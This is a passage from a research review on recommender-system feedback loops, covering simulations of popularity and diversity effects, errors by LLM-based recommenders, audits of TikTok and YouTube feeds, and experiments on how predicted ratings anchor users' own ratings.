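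The study compares a system based on similar users, a form of matrix factorization called BPR, and a plain popularity ranking. Under all three, the recommended films became more popular on average with each round, most steeply under BPR. Some simple algebra shows why. If recommended films are more popular than the films in the record by some average gap, then adding K choices to a record of D ratings raises the record's average popularity by

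gap × K / (D + K)

If each user makes one choice per round, each round closes about 0.6% of the gap. The next recommender learns from a record in which popular films are slightly more common, and the process repeats. The argument assumes that the system already favours popular films, so it explains why an existing bias grows but not where it comes from.

The mix of genres in users' profiles also moved further from its starting point with every round. Women's profiles moved toward the initial average of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings because men had given 75% of the total. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average. The profiles of the two groups became much more alike, and individual women's profiles changed more than men's.

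The paper attributes this to the larger group's ratings dominating the recommendations. Profile length may also have contributed. Women had rated 144 films on average and men 174. If everyone adds 20 films, the new ones make up 12% of an average woman's profile but 10% of an average man's, so the same recommendations would change the woman's profile more.

The invented ratings also look odd. The formula multiplies the film's average rating by the spread of the user's ratings, adds the user's average rating and some noise, and caps the result at 5. For a user with an average of 3.7 and a spread of 1, and a film with an average of 3.5, the total before noise is 7.2, so the film almost always gets a 5. This could distort the system based on similar users, which relies on ratings. The other two systems don't use the rating values and show the same overall pattern, so the main findings probably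 don't depend on the formula.

### The diversity paradox

Several studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's total consumption on fewer items, a pattern researchers call the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found it among simulated Amazon shoppers. When shoppers went from ignoring recommendations to relying on them completely, the average individual Gini, which is lower when consumption is more even, fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. The purchases of the least active tenth of shoppers hardly changed.

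In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues revised this interpretation in a broader study that simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners with 9,254 artists. The Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, so buying two brands of coffee would count as buying the same item twice.

The simulation begins with six months of real data and then runs for 24 months:

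- On each simulated day, a user makes as many choices as the real person made that day.
- The adoption rate sets the chance that a choice comes from the system's 20 recommendations, where items with higher scores are more likely.
- For the remaining choices, the user picks from a separate set of candidates. Popular items make up 40% of this set, items from the user's own history another 40%, and random items new to the user 20%.
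- At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the choices so far. After the first year, it uses only the last twelve months and the initial data.

Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders, from a simple one based on similar items to several neural networks, at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had much lower individual Ginis under every recommender. On Amazon, the differences were small, and under some recommenders consumption was least varied at intermediate adoption rates.

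Within each run, however, the average individual Gini rose month after month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

Two invented listeners show how both patterns can occur together. One chooses alone, like the listener in the previous section, and each month plays a favourite song six times and four new songs once each. The other follows recommendations, and each month plays a favourite three times and seven new songs once each. Neither ever changes these habits. Their Ginis, calculated from all their plays so far, are:

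| Plays counted up to | Chooses alone | Follows recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Month 3 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Month 12 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Month 24 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The listener who follows recommendations has the lower Gini throughout and does hear more varied music. Both Ginis rise only because plays accumulate.

Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the effect of following recommendations, because the users and the number of choices are the same. A steeper increase over time at higher adoption rates would suggest that the recommender contributed to the rise, but the increase was similar at every adoption rate, including zero.

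### Why the Gini rises without recommendations

The candidate set could produce part of the rise, because users who choose alone get 40% of their options from the items they have consumed most. However, this cannot explain the rise at an adoption rate of 1, where users never choose from the candidate set.

The rule for choosing among the candidates contains a feedback loop of its own. Apart from random noise and a small bonus for rare items, it amounts to

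chance of choosing an item ∝ (1 + total purchases of the item)^(user's Gini / τ)

Here τ sets how random the user's choices are. With a τ of 1, a user with a Gini of 0.4 is about six times as likely to choose an item with 1,000 purchases as one with 10. With a Gini of 0.6, the same user is about 15 times as likely. Users whose histories have become more concentrated therefore favour popular items more strongly, which could concentrate their histories further. The rule does not account for how much the user likes a particular item, and personal taste enters only through the items that come from the user's own history.

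Calculating the Gini from cumulative counts could explain its rise at every adoption rate. The causes could also differ at the two extremes, with habit raising the Gini when users choose alone and repeated recommendations raising it when they don't. On Last.fm, the Gini rose quickly and then levelled off, much as in the table. On Amazon, it rose in almost a straight line for two years, which accumulation explains less well unless people buy so rarely that their counts take years to build up.

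Barlacchi and colleagues do not separate these causes. Two further tests could do so, one recalculating the Gini for separate periods with equal numbers of choices and the other removing the user's own history from the candidate set. Without such tests, the rise is weak evidence that recommendations narrow individual consumption.

The size of the gain in individual diversity is uncertain too. The 2025 study found a clear gain on Amazon and the 2026 study found a small one, but they used different recommenders, rules for selecting shoppers and retraining periods. The gain also depends on what people would do without recommendations. In these simulations, 80% of people's own options are popular items or old favourites, so even a recommender that makes safe suggestions may add variety.

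The evidence for collective concentration is stronger, because the concentration appears in comparisons of users with different adoption rates at the same date. On Amazon, the collective Gini under one recommender, SpectralCF, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Under that system and two others, the average overlap between shoppers more than doubled. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

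These effects vary with the recommender and the catalogue. On Last.fm, overlap between users rose by 15% at most, and the system based on similar items slightly reduced it. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, retrained eight algorithms on four film, music and shopping datasets. They too found that some algorithms reduced diversity and increased popularity bias over time. Neural models were sometimes less accurate than older methods, but they covered the catalogue and limited popularity bias well.

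### The amplification paradox

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "amplification paradox" for the contrast between automated accounts, which reach extreme videos by blindly following recommendations, and real users, who mostly reach them by other routes. They use a simulation to show how both findings can be true.

The simulation has 600 users, spread from left to right politically, and 600 videos. Of the videos, 200 are in the centre, 125 each on the left and right, and 75 each on the far left and far right. Each user has a fixed utility for each video, which measures how much it appeals to them. The more extreme the topic, the fewer users find it appealing. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar histories and suggests 20 videos that those ten have watched.

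The researchers filled the system with histories of users who chose according to their own utilities. They then added a new user with one video in their history and let this user choose in one of two ways.

In the first test, the new user picked recommendations at random, much as an automated account does. Wherever this user started, the share of recommended videos that were far-left or far-right rose. When the user started with one far-right video, about 13% of the first recommendations were far-right, close to the 12.5% share of such videos in the catalogue. By the twentieth step, about 17% of recommendations were far-right.

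In the second test, the new user was more likely to choose videos with higher utility. The researchers compared these choices with those that a user with the same preference would make from the whole catalogue without a recommender. With the recommender, users never chose far-left or far-right videos more often than without it, and on average they chose them less often. The system rarely offered such videos to users who started in the centre, because it learned from what they picked.

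By this standard, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content, even though a user who blindly followed its recommendations saw more and more of it. The result depends only on how few people like a topic, not on whether the topic is political. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect that the same could happen with harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry.

They compare their simulation to an existence proof, meaning that it shows one way the two findings can both be true. They tried only one set of parameters, so the result does not show that YouTube works this way. The simulation also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it cannot show whether someone who keeps seeing far-right videos comes to like them more. "Amplification" here means that people consume more of something than they would choose for themselves.

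Simulations in which users choose recommendations at random could overstate how far a recommender moves people's consumption. Holzleitner and colleagues, for example, have users pick this way from the top 30 recommendations. Such users never turn down a bad recommendation in favour of a better one, so the system does not get the feedback that kept extreme videos rare in the second test.

### Language models inside the loop

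Some recommenders now use large language models, which can add their own errors to the feedback loop. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three such systems. One generates synthetic reactions to items that have none yet, and another writes profiles of users and items. Both add their output to an ordinary recommender's training data. The third uses a language model to recommend items directly.

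Park and colleagues ran the systems on MovieLens films, Amazon books and Yelp businesses for five periods, retraining them after each. Each simulated user received one recommendation for every item the real person had consumed in that period. By default, the simulation counted every recommended item as consumed. The researchers describe this as a stress test, not a realistic picture of how people use such systems.

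When GPT-4o guessed the occupations of MovieLens users from their film histories, 93% of its answers were wrong. It described many users as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. Retraining did not correct the profile errors, and the error rate for occupations stayed above 93% throughout. In the system that names items directly, 4% of film recommendations, 7% of book recommendations and 13% of Yelp business recommendations were not in the catalogue.

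The two systems that add to the training data recommended more popular items than people had chosen. The system that names items directly did not, or did so slightly less. Park and colleagues suggest that the items this system invents may make its lists look more varied than they are. Over the five periods, recommendations generally shifted further toward popular items.

They also report a more unusual effect in the system that names items directly. Two groups of MovieLens users moved apart, with the distance between the centres of their embeddings growing from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups had almost the same mix of genres and received similarly popular films, so the split did not seem to reflect different tastes. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed a much weaker trend or none.

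This distance is difficult to interpret. Embeddings can grow longer in training for reasons unrelated to users, and longer embeddings are further apart. The researchers also defined the groups by their positions in the last period and traced them back. Groups chosen because they are far apart at the end will tend to look closer together earlier, even if the embeddings move at random. The comparison with LightGCN helps only if its embeddings are about as stable from one training to the next as the other model's.

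Park and colleagues then used the language model's attention weights to find which item in each user's history influenced the model most. For 86% to 92% of users, the system itself had recommended that item earlier. When real choices replaced half of the recommended items, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. The model could be relying on its own past output, or it could be giving the most weight to recent items, whatever their source, since recommendations made up all of the recent history in the first case and half of it in the second.

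Real choices also improved accuracy. On the film data, recall (the share of a user's actual later choices that the system recommends) fell by up to 6% over five periods when every recommendation counted as consumed. When real choices replaced half of the items, recall rose by 24%. Some decline is expected in a system that trains only on its own recommendations, because it gets no new information about its users.

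The models in the main tests, GPT-4o and the small open model OPT-6.7B, are now well behind the best available. Newer models would probably invent fewer items, but they might still guess occupations badly because a list of films is weak evidence of someone's job. When the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B to write the profiles, both produced occupations that were not in the data, such as "film enthusiast".

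### How the simulated people behave

The studies differ as much in their users as in their recommenders:

| Study | How a user chooses or reacts | What represents the user's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Likes or skips each item shown | A probability of liking that is higher than the system's estimate for items with positive scores and lower for items with negative scores |
| Chaney and colleagues | Weighs known value against position in the list | A fixed value for each item |
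| *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* | By position in the list | Only the profile, which recommendations change |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | From recommendations, or from hits, old favourites and random new items | Only the user's own history |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | At random from 30 recommendations | Nothing beyond the recorded ratings |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | By utility, or at random | A fixed utility for each item |
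| Park and colleagues | Accepts everything, or half recommendations and half real choices | The real choices, where the simulation includes them |

Simulations are most informative when they change one thing and keep the users the same. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed only how a new user picks from the list, and this reversed the conclusion about extreme content. Chaney and colleagues used an ideal system as a comparison to separate the similarity due to shared tastes from the similarity the recommender adds. This comparison isn't possible on a live platform, because nobody knows its users' true tastes.

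Only Kalimeris and colleagues let users' tastes change, and they assume the direction of the change. The other simulations can show that exposure, consumption or the system's estimate narrows, but not that people come to want less variety. Jiang and colleagues, who simulated growing interest, also set the strength of each reaction at random rather than measuring it in real people. A simulation could test preference amplification more directly if its rule for changing tastes came from an experiment that varied what people saw and then measured what they liked.

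## What test accounts and user logs show on real platforms

Without experimenting on a platform's users, outside researchers can study its recommendations by running scripted test accounts and recording what they are shown, or by collecting records of what real people saw and chose. Test accounts have no tastes, so they can only show how exposure responds to a given pattern of behaviour. Records of real people also cover consumption, but changes in what people choose may reflect both the recommender's influence and shifts in interest that would have happened anyway.

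### How fast TikTok concentrates on an interest

Many recent audits study TikTok, whose For You feed plays one recommended video after another. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 test accounts in the United States in summer 2024. A script gave each account an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether the video matched that interest. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. The account skipped other videos after playing 5% to 10% of their length. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos.

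| Interest | Videos before the feed shifted (average) | Share of matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

The shift usually came within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. TikTok removed the accounts that showed no particular interest, so the researchers had no neutral feed for comparison. Instead, they compared the final share of gaming videos in gaming accounts' feeds with the share before the shift and with the share that food accounts saw. They did the same for food videos in food accounts' feeds. The final shares were well above both baselines.

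Even for the gaming accounts, about a third of the videos remained unrelated to gaming. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video, so the feed mixed in gaming videos at a nearly constant rate.

The simplest version of the 2021 model would predict something different. In that model, an account that always likes one kind of video and always skips the rest pushes its embedding up forever, because the predicted chance of liking never quite reaches 100%. A softmax recommender would eventually show the account almost nothing but that kind of video. TikTok seems to keep part of the feed for other material, though Baumann and colleagues point out that a week is too short to tell whether the share levels off permanently.

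The accounts with two interests reacted the same way to gaming and food, but the researchers estimate that these accounts' feeds settled at 49% gaming and 18% food. Food had a much smaller share than in the feeds of the food-only accounts. Football similarly lost exposure in Ruth's app because bread scored higher. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be more plentiful or easier for the system to classify, but they cannot determine the cause from their data.

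They also report that hashtag variety declined over time, but they measured it as the number of different hashtags seen so far divided by the total number seen, which tends to fall in any long feed as hashtags repeat. The comparison between accounts is more informative, as accounts with more matching videos saw fewer different hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Some of this correlation is expected, because videos on one topic tend to share hashtags.

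*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier audits had used the website. Each test account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. A comparison account skipped everything.

| Topic | Share of the feed, interested account | Share of the feed, comparison account |
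|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

Sports betting reached the same share as cooking, although it was far rarer in the comparison feed. How common a topic is overall therefore cannot fully explain how much of it an interested account sees. The true cooking share was probably higher than measured, because the language model that labelled the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a test.

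### What happens when the account changes its behaviour

Kaplan and colleagues also copied accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok as an account watched videos, then sent the same data on behalf of new accounts. In a test, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original. The researchers could then make accounts with the same history behave differently.

In one experiment, researchers copied an account with an interest in cooking and ran the copies for another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. For copies that marked each cooking video "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75%, which was not statistically different from the share for an account with no history. These copies had watched each video before marking it, so the button outweighed the viewing time. But users may not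 find the button, because it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

The researchers repeated the comparison of skipping with the button five times for each of the three topics. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. They then had some accounts start watching the topic again, while others with the same history kept rejecting it. Accounts that went back to the topic saw significantly more of it in 11 of 15 runs if they had skipped it before, and in 5 of 15 if they had used the button.

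Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry about people who are trying to give up a habit. But a system that responds to behaviour should show more of a topic to someone who starts watching it again. To find out whether the old interest makes the topic return faster, the researchers would also need an account that takes up the topic for the first time.

### Topics that lose ground

Feeds concentrate on some interests more than others. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts with American locations on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts were assigned a stance on the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and also responded to cooking videos. The researchers used a language model to check each video's description and audio transcript. If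 the video fitted the account, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

Personalization was much stronger for cooking than for the contested topics, except US politics. For vaccination and climate change, the feed moved strongly toward the neutral topic. Because the accounts responded to both kinds of video, the result shows which of two interests the feed came to favor, much as with gaming and food. It does not show that the system would stop recommending vaccination videos to someone who watched nothing else.

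Feeds generally favoured an account's own side of an issue, but on US politics they drifted toward videos opposing the right. Earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed viewers to the right, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the change.

In the 2025 study *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, simulated viewers started from videos about the South China Sea and the Taiwanese election. Relevance to those topics dropped right after the first recommendation, and the feed moved toward entertainment and other non-political videos. Watching for longer made the drift more sustained. If the simulated viewers gave the same attention to every recommended video, their behaviour gave the system little signal to keep recommending political ones.

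Recommendations for vaccination videos on the main YouTube site showed a similar pattern. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* traced recommendations from a World Health Organization video and found that most led to provaccine videos or other health topics, and very few to antivaccine videos. The study also compared automated methods with real people who searched for antivaccine content. The real users were recommended fewer irrelevant videos and more provaccine ones, so tests using accounts without a history can misrepresent what people see.

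### Political videos on YouTube

Much of the older research is about whether YouTube leads people to extreme politics. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of YouTube and problematic content. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. The reviewers caution that researchers' models may not match how the real system works.

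In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and had the account follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as autoplay would.

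The first homepage recommendation was very left for 58% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the shares were 34% and 48%. The homepage leaned the same way as the account's viewing history but was less one-sided, since the history came entirely from one category.

Following recommendations added little to this. Very-left accounts got no lasting increase in very-left videos. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos after 20 steps than at the start, down from a peak of 70% more after the first step. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of videos on the account's own side moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones.

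Haroon and colleagues found a clearer increase in recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Their share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined somewhat. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one video from these channels. These figures are consistent, since if each of 20 videos has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of encountering at least one is about one in three.

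Two audits of YouTube published in the same year disagree about the direction of its bias. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, even on the homepages of accounts that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, found a tilt to the left using six types of simulated user. *YouTube’s recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports that YouTube moved users away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. This result concerns how quickly an account left a category, whereas Haroon and colleagues measured what an account was shown after its training. Both audits would also count a move toward the centre differently from a preference for one side, so their findings conflict less than the labels "left-leaning"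 and "right-leaning" suggest.

### Accounts that copy a real viewer

An audit like Haroon and colleagues' shows where recommendations lead an account that always accepts them, but not whether a person would have watched something milder or more extreme without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed their accounts to make this comparison.

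They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained substantial amounts of far-right video. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. They then split up for the next 60 videos:

- One account kept copying the real person's history.
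- One always took the first recommendation in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations.
- One picked at random from the first 15 homepage recommendations.

The difference between the first account and each of the others shows how much the person's actual viewing differed from what the recommender alone would have supplied.

The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the far-right viewers themselves had, while the differences for centrist viewers were small. In the study's regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap for far-right viewers by 0.002 to 0.003. Forty such videos would widen it by about 0.1, more than the standard deviation of the partisanship scores (0.08). The gap did not grow as the accounts kept following recommendations. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

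After watching a burst of two to four far-right videos, people tended to watch more far-right videos than the recommender would have supplied. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a burst reflects a change in what the person wants rather than an overreaction by the recommender.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when a viewer starts watching different videos. Test accounts followed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist videos. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

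Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results agree with Haroon and colleagues' more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups found that recommendations lean the same way as the viewing history, but less strongly. Their conclusions differ because Haroon and colleagues compared the recommendations with a balanced feed and saw a bias, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what heavy partisans actually watched and saw moderation.

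The counterfactual design separates the effect of current recommendations from the user's current choices, but it cannot show what shaped those choices. The real viewers had used YouTube before and during the recorded period. If earlier recommendations had strengthened someone's taste for far-right videos, the comparison would count that taste as the person's own preference. The design therefore cannot rule out preference amplification over months or years.

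The experiment also has narrower limits. The histories come from desktop computers, and the accounts went through months of viewing in two or three days. YouTube had already changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the results do not apply to earlier years. The measure covers partisanship but not variety, so a feed containing only football highlights would count as fully moderate.

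Platforms can also recommend people to follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier audit of Twitter's friend recommender, in which accounts that ignored its suggestions built more uniform networks than accounts that accepted them. People's choices without a recommender are not necessarily more varied.

### How long an audit stays true

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025. The work took about nine person-months. Some of the original code was missing or incomplete, the website had changed, and TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards.

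The researchers first ran two accounts with identical behaviour to see how much feeds differ by chance. The hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10%, compared with 35% in an audit about three years earlier. Any comparison between two accounts therefore needs to allow for large random differences. About one video in four was an advertisement, which may limit how much of a feed can match an interest.

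The results depended on how personalization was measured. One common measure is based on the assumption that videos in a personalized feed are less popular. Accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer seemed less personalized by this measure, because the average popularity of their videos fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their comparison accounts. On a measure based on hashtags, watching for longer was the only action that made an account's feed less like its comparison account's, but only by one or two percentage points.

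In earlier audits, following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching now mattered more. When they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most records contained the viewing history but no likes or follows. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, so TikTok may have ignored the likes and follows. This could also have weakened the signals from Pecher and colleagues' accounts, which used the website, although the videos they watched in full should still have counted.

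Mosnar and colleagues also followed accounts with a broad set of interests, including food, games, pets and comedy. About 36% of the videos these accounts saw carried a matching hashtag. The share rose steadily for accounts that signalled interest only by watching. For accounts that also liked matching videos, it fell until about the thousandth video, then rose above the share for watching alone. An audit of these accounts that stopped after 500 videos would have shown only the decline.

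### What donated TikTok histories contain

European law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and researchers can ask them to donate it. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* describes a 2023 system that lets donors remove personal details before they send their data. Such records show real people with varied interests, who skip videos, get bored and come back, but researchers can't control what they do.

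In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 donors. They counted a video as personalized if it matched the donor's earlier behaviour in at least one of seven ways. For example, a video counted if it shared a hashtag with one the donor had liked among the previous 50, or if its creator had already appeared in those 50.

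Slightly more than half of the videos met this test. Some would match by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between donors and found that about 20% still matched. They conclude that TikTok draws on known interests for 30% to 50% of its recommendations. A simple correction gives a figure in that range. If a share p of the feed is personalized and 20% of the rest matches by accident, then

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

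which makes p about 38%.

The share of personalized videos rose at first, partly because there were few previous videos for the earliest ones to match, then stayed stable from about the 100th video to the 1,000th. This share measures how the videos shown relate to past behaviour, so it could stay the same even if the personalized videos came from fewer and fewer topics.

Vombatkere and colleagues also found that the most personalized quarter of donors had liked 14% of their videos, while the least personalized quarter had liked 3%. They conclude that liking is one of the main drivers of personalization. But their counting rule could produce this difference by itself, because someone who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the last 50 for a new one to match, while someone who likes 3% has one or two.

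*Counting How the Seconds Count*, a newer study by Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), covers longer periods and uses donated histories with more than 2.65 million videos. The researchers used a model that processes picture and sound to group the videos by content, because hashtags can mislead. For example, the same hashtag may refer to red hair dye and red food dye.

On any one day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed often. A day's viewing can thus look narrow even if a person's viewing over several months is broad. Feeds also became more individual over time instead of converging on trending videos, whereas users in Chaney and colleagues' simulations became more similar. The growing differences between feeds don't show whether the range of each person's viewing grew or shrank.

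The changing topics are evidence against a simple form of preference amplification in which one interest becomes dominant and remains so. They are compatible with a series of shorter episodes, like the swings in Curmei and colleagues' model of operant conditioning. But trends, seasons and new videos could produce the same pattern without any such mechanism.

Masood and colleagues also found that recommendations did not reflect what a user had just done, contrary to what many users believe. This is consistent with the audits, in which accounts had to send the same signal for dozens of videos before the feed shifted.

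### Films, songs and news

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and others as showing that collaborative filtering reduces the diversity of content over time. The study, which followed users of the film site MovieLens, did find that the recommended films became slightly less varied over time, but it also found that this narrowing was weaker for people who took the recommendations than for people who did not.

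On Spotify, by contrast, Anderson and others found in 2020 that music people reached through recommendations was less varied than music they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over time did so by moving away from recommended music.

Neither study randomly assigned users to follow recommendations. A film enthusiast who has already seen the hits may turn to the recommender for something unusual, while a listener who wants familiar background music may let the app choose it. Such differences could produce both results even if the recommender had no effect on taste. The two studies observe exposure and consumption. The difference between films and songs may also reflect how people use the two services, since people often replay a song but rarely watch the same film every day.

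News logs show that users' clicks can be much less varied than the recommendations they receive. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses data in which the top news category had 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks. The service would therefore seem more varied to an operator who looked only at recommendations than to one who looked only at clicks.

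Part of the gap comes from people with too few clicks to show much variety. Among users with at least ten clicks, the difference in category diversity was only 0.01. The mix of categories still differed between clicks and recommendations. This could reflect readers' preferences, the layout of the page or both.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* cites work by Bakshy and others, who found that Facebook's selection of political news and users' own choices both made what people saw more politically uniform.

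### Why the findings disagree

Researchers often reach different conclusions because they compare recommendations with different things.

| Study | Comparison | What it observes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The feed before it shifted, and accounts with another interest | Exposure | The signalled interest takes up half to two thirds of the feed |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Accounts that skip everything | Exposure | It takes up about two fifths of the first 200 videos |
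| Haroon and colleagues | Accounts with other politics, and the start of the trail | Exposure | The homepage matches the account's politics, with little increase in extremity along the trail |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | What the real viewer watched next | Exposure against consumption | Recommendations are less partisan than heavy partisans' own viewing |
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Feeds shuffled between people | Exposure | The personalized share is stable after 100 videos |
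| Masood and colleagues | The same people at other times | Exposure and consumption | Few topics on any one day, but changing ones |

A test account that likes every gaming video and follows every creator sends a far more consistent signal than a person does, so it probably overstates how quickly a typical feed narrows. Test accounts that accept every recommendation can also give misleading results, as the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues showed for extreme content.

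Results also vary by platform and period. Those for YouTube's sidebar don't apply to its homepage, and TikTok's website seems to handle likes differently from the app. TikTok's apparent political lean changed between the audits of the 2024 election and those of late 2025, so an audit that was correct at the time may not describe the current system well.

People who believe that recommenders narrow what users see can cite how quickly TikTok's feed shifts. In less than two hours, an interest can grow from a small part of the feed to half of it or more, and a second interest can get less space even if the viewer reacts to both the same way. Viewers may not notice what has disappeared, and skipping unwanted videos only partly removes them from the feed.

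People who put more weight on users' own choices can point out that a recommender is supposed to find what people like. The TikTok feeds still contained many unrelated videos, YouTube's sidebar dropped an old interest after about 30 videos, and heavy partisans chose more partisan material than the system offered them. People's topics also kept changing in the donated histories.

The first argument is convincing about exposure, and the second about how much people's choices contribute to consumption, but neither shows whether the tastes behind those choices have changed. A person who watches more gaming videos after a month on TikTok may have come to like gaming more, or may have found more good videos about it. Telling these apart takes randomized trials. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* ran such trials, giving some viewers balanced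 recommendations and others slanted ones.

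## Experiments on whether recommendations change what people like

The theory of preference amplification assumes drift, meaning that people come to like an item more when the system already scores it highly. Randomized experiments can test this by giving similar groups of people different recommendations. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the recommendations or from chance.

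The experiments below measured how people rated an item, what they consumed, or what they thought about politics. None tracked people's taste for a type of content over months, which would be the most direct test.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some sites show a predicted rating beside an item, such as "4 stars for you". Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues altered such predictions in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). People rated the item themselves, from 1 to 5 stars, right after watching or reading it.

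In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw an invented prediction of 1.5 stars, some saw 4.5, and a control group saw none. In the second, 197 people each watched an episode of a show that was new to them. A working recommender predicted their ratings, and the researchers showed the prediction unchanged, 1.5 stars too high, 1.5 stars too low, or not at all. In the third, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more, with predictions that were either accurate or off by up to 1.5 stars.

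| Item | Gap between highest and lowest predictions | Gap between people's own ratings | Change per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom episode | 3 stars | 0.70 stars | 0.23 |
| Episode of a new show | 3 stars | 0.52 stars | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 3 stars | 1.06 stars | 0.35 |

A later overview, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), gives 0.35 as the typical change per star. That matches the result for jokes, but the change in the television experiments was only about half to two thirds as large.

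The effect also depended on trust in the recommender. When the researchers described it as an early test version, the gap for the sitcom shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

### A changed rating or a changed taste?

Some people in the sitcom experiment saw the prediction before the episode and others only afterwards. If a high prediction made the episode more enjoyable, it should have had a larger effect on people who saw it first. The gap was 0.70 stars for those who saw the prediction first and 0.55 for those who saw it afterwards, which was not a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably acts as an anchor, shifting the ratings people report toward it without changing how much they enjoy the episode.

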